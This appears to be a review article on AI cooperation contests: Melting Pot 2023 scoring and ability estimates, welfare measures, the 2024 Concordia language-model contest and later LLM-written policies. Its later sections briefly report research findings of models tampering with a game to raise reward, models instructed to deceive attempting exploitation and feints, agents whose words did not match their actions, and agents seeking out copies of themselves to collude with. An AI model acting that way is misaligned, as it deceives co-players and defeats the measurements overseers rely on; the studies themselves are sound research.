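The entry's base chance is 0.837. With none of the seven demands present, its expected score is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, one of the seven factors changes to 0.416, and the expected score falls by about half, to 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or about 0.14.

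Suppose another entry has a base chance of 0.81 and a reciprocity ability of 0.82. Its expected score is about 0.23 whether or not the scenario requires reciprocity. This is lower than the Team 1 entry's score in scenarios that don't require reciprocity, but higher in those that do. If most scenarios don't require it, the entry that is better at reciprocating can rank lower.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the contest. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than some of the leaders for reciprocity, convention following and dealing with prosocial newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure did not differ significantly between entries. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, and the researchers concluded that the leaders plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. Several entries that used learning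 also had high base chances, so hand-written rules alone do not explain them.

The link between base chance and overall score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is partly built into the model. Many of the demands apply to only a few scenarios, so most of the factors in most predictions are the base chance. An entry with high scores will therefore tend to have a high base chance, however it achieved them. Small differences in base chance also have a large effect. Lowering the Team 1 entry's from 0.837 to 0.80 would reduce its expected score when no demands apply from 0.29 to 0.21. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following, which is stronger evidence.

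A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require cooperation. Tešić and colleagues dropped six distinct demands because these were not associated with lower scores, but a demand could show no such association simply because most entries met it well. They acknowledge that some of the omitted demands might represent important abilities, and that they had too little data to explore this.

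The ability estimates may also reflect skill at particular games, because the model does not account for the substrate. In the public scenarios, for example, players who reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma. If the final scenarios followed the same pattern, Team 1's low estimate for reciprocity could partly reflect its poor results in Prisoner's Dilemma.

Its very high estimate as a visitor can also be interpreted in more than one way. Some of the public visitor scenarios placed focal agents among altruists who clean the river, players who always cooperate, or residents who do nothing. An agent can do well in these scenarios by fitting in or by taking advantage of the other players.

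The labels predicted scores poorly for several entries, and for two of the weakest they did no better than the entry's average score. Even where the predictions were good enough to use, the estimates for some abilities were imprecise. For instance, the Team 1 entry's teaching ability could plausibly be well below or well above its base chance.

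## What the organisers would change in later cooperation contests

After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams substrate by substrate, measured social welfare in several ways and tested agents in more varied scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also wanted better labels for what each scenario demands of an agent. In 2024, many of the same organisers partly tried some of these ideas in a second contest, this time with language models.

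### Ranking by substrate

Because the 2023 ranking averaged the four substrate scores, a specialist could beat a more consistent team, as in this invented example:

| Team | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| All-rounder | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.175 |

The specialist wins on average score, although it loses to the all-rounder in three of the four games and to the best baseline in two. If the organisers instead averaged each team's place across the games, the all-rounder would win with an average place of 1.25, against 1.75 for the specialist.

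Trivedi and colleagues don't say how they would combine the four rankings. If they averaged places, the winner could depend on which other teams entered. Suppose three more teams enter, each scoring 2.0 in the first game and 0.3 in the rest. The all-rounder drops to fifth in the first game, so its average place becomes 2. The specialist's average stays at 1.75, so it wins again, even though neither team's scores have changed. Capping the substrate scores would avoid this. With a cap of 1.5, the specialist would average 0.925 and lose regardless of which other teams entered.

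The organisers published the top twelve teams' returns in each substrate but did not re-rank the teams, and nobody appears to have done so since. Tešić and colleagues have made their data public, so a re-ranking should be possible. It could well change the top places, because the two leading teams had uneven results. But it would not help the background players, since a team that exploited them in all four substrates would still come first.

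### Measuring everyone's welfare

The organisers measured social welfare as the total reward of all players, known as utilitarian welfare. They chose this measure for simplicity and mentioned two alternatives. Nash welfare is the product of the players' rewards, and Rawlsian welfare is the reward of the worst-off player.

These measures can give different results for the same behaviour. Suppose three neighbours in Territory: Rooms would each earn 10 points if they left one another alone. Two of them kill the third early and split its walls, so the rewards become 15, 15 and 0. Utilitarian welfare is still 30, but Nash welfare falls from 1,000 to 0 and Rawlsian welfare from 10 to 0. Nash welfare can be misleading in Allelopathic Harvest, where penalties can push a player's score below zero, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

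Background return is a simpler check. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a secondary measure, because trained agents' effect on background players might indicate how those agents would affect people. The paper also suggested measuring how evenly the background players share any benefit or harm. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2022, so the organisers already had a way to detect the problem but did not use it in the ranking.

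A higher background return is not always a sign of cooperation. In at least four of the 22 public scenarios, the background players never clean, always defect or attack their neighbours. If a focal agent cooperates fully with a player who always defects, it earns 0 and the defector earns 5. If it defects too, each earns 1. Cooperating therefore gives a higher background return (5 rather than 1) and higher utilitarian welfare (5 rather than 2), while defecting gives higher Nash and Rawlsian welfare.

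The organisers could count the background players' return only in scenarios where those players are cooperative or harmless. They could also compare that return with what the same players earn alongside a reference agent, to show whether a team's agents made them worse off. Teams would still tune their agents to the score, but they would lose points for defecting on cooperators or killing idle neighbours.

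### More varied scenarios and better labels

More varied scenarios would mean adding behaviour that teams had not seen, rather than new mixtures of familiar bots. For example, the descriptions of the public Clean Up scenarios do not mention any player that zaps free riders, and rules tuned to those scenarios would be less useful against one. The organisers would have to train and check each new bot, and make sure a cooperative agent had a reasonable way to respond to it.

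Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests use more of Melting Pot's substrates, though not necessarily ones hidden from teams. Organisers could go further and test agents in games that teams had not seen. An entry like Marlshmallows', which had a separate program for each substrate, would not work in a hidden game. But failures would be harder to interpret, because an agent might do badly from not knowing the rules rather than from failing to cooperate.

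Tešić and colleagues recommend labels that do not duplicate one another, apply to more scenarios and are associated with lower scores. The organisers would also need scenarios that separate the abilities being labelled, for instance some that require teaching without sanctioning, or the reverse. Better labels could help organisers notice before a contest if agents can do well in too many scenarios without cooperating, but they would not change the ranking.

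### The 2024 Concordia contest

The organisers' proposal for the next contest, *The Concordia Contest*, presented it as building on the Melting Pot contest. It took place at NeurIPS 2024 and used language-model agents in worlds made of text. A program called the game master describes each situation, decides what happens when agents act and works out their scores. There were five settings:

- friends choosing which pub to visit
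- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing games such as Prisoner's Dilemma

Each team submitted a single agent for all five settings. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts. The game gave each agent a character and life history that its team did not know in advance. This made it harder to do what the 2023 winner had done and write a separate strategy for each game.

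The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports 197 participants, 878 attempted submissions and 25 teams in the final evaluation. Far fewer people took part than in the Melting Pot contest, but about as many teams reached the final evaluation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had promised on its contest page, *Concordia Contest 2024*, to rank agents by average returns. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, however, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used Elo, the chess rating system, for their main comparison because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. Elo depends on how often one agent beats another, not by how much, so it also reduces the advantage of a specialist with one very high score.

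The five finalists and a baseline called the rational agent then played one another:

| Agent | First-round Elo (place) | Final Elo (place) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
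| In2AI Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that looked for common ground between the other players while taking its own expected profit into account. Megamind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, fell from first place to last. The first-round leaders were very close, since a 24-point Elo lead means winning only about 53% of the time. Even so, Megamind finished below a baseline it had beaten comfortably in the first round, so its success depended heavily on its opponents.

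Smith and colleagues also recalculated the rankings with several voting methods, which the Melting Pot organisers had not done. Depending on the method, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth in the first round. In the final, Elo and all three voting rules agreed on the top three.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Fifteen entries ranked above the rational agent, but only five were significantly better. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation, so overfitting may have been a problem again. There were only 14 held-out scenarios, and the language model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced meaningless output. It was small even for a 2024 model, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate.

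The organisers improved the labels by writing them before the contest began, and their analysis of agents' abilities took the setting into account. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But in the organisers' summary, "coordination", "hidden information" and "social networks" still all describe only the pub setting, so an agent's coordination score could just reflect how good it was at choosing pubs.

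The contest did not rank teams on background return. The organisers again assumed that agents would have to cooperate to do well, though they designed most scenarios to make this true. They also had a language model rate the agents' transcripts for traits such as fairness and aggressiveness, and found that better ratings went with higher returns. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because participants often found that their agents' words did not match their actions.

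Two teams again tried to identify allies. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it had found likely colluders. They came 20th and 23rd by Elo, so the approach was much less successful than in Melting Pot.

### Policies written by language models

Language models can now do much of the step-by-step tuning that helped the hand-written entries in 2023. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two models to write Python policies for versions of Clean Up and Gathering, an apple-collecting game. After each of three tests, the model received its previous code and the results, then wrote an improved version.

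The Clean Up version had ten players, who paid one point each time they cleaned. The table shows the group's total reward per step with policies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and with two simpler baselines:

| Policy | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | −0.16 |
| Hand-written: eat the nearest apple, never clean | 0.10 |
| Gemini, first attempt | 0.45 |
| Gemini, revised using reward alone | 1.79 |
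| Gemini, revised using reward and social measures | 2.75 |

The social measures covered efficiency, equality, peace and how long the apples lasted. The model was instructed to maximise reward whether or not it received these measures, but they helped it work out what had gone wrong. Having too few cleaners can produce the same reward as having too many, but with too few the apples run out early, while with too many rewards become unequal because the cleaners earn less. With this information, the model wrote rules that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. In an example written from reward alone, only four of the ten agents could ever clean.

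This is another reason to measure welfare in several ways, since the measurements can help designers improve agents as well as help organisers judge them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Gallego ran each version only three times and the results overlapped. Both baselines were also weak, and much simpler than the rules that won in 2023.

The task was also easier than the contest because the programs could see the whole map and every player ran the same code, so none had to recognise or cooperate with strangers. Each agent also had its own number, which the code could use to assign jobs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which uses the same approach, notes that a single shared program can therefore produce both cleaners and harvesters. Gallego also found that a model asked to cheat could write policies that tampered with the game to raise their reward.

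Other researchers have let programs read each other's code before they play. This could make cooperation with strangers safer, because a program can check how another will respond instead of relying on a greeting. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly rewrite a policy in response to another player's code. The method worked in simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game.

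Readable code does not guarantee honesty, though. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write new programs over ten rounds of a social dilemma, with each side able to study the other's code. The models instructed to deceive when it was useful attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints.

### Newer results on Melting Pot

In their 2024 report, Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot unsolved. Later studies have reported better results on some of its games, but without repeating the contest's test. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), a new training method reached a normalised return of 100% in Clean Up, compared with 86.2% for MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm. The scale appears to give 100% to the best method in the comparison and 0% to the worst, so a score of 100%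 does not mean the method solved the game, and it cannot be compared with the contest scores.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes a test closer to the hidden-game idea. Agents train on five Melting Pot substrates and then play a sixth, from a set that includes Clean Up and a Prisoner's Dilemma game. This tests whether they can cope with a new game rather than new players in a familiar one.

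Nobody appears to have published results for newer agents on the contest's 51 held-out scenarios, so the 2023 scores remain the most recent direct comparison. It is unclear how well current language models, or the programs they write, would do on the same test.
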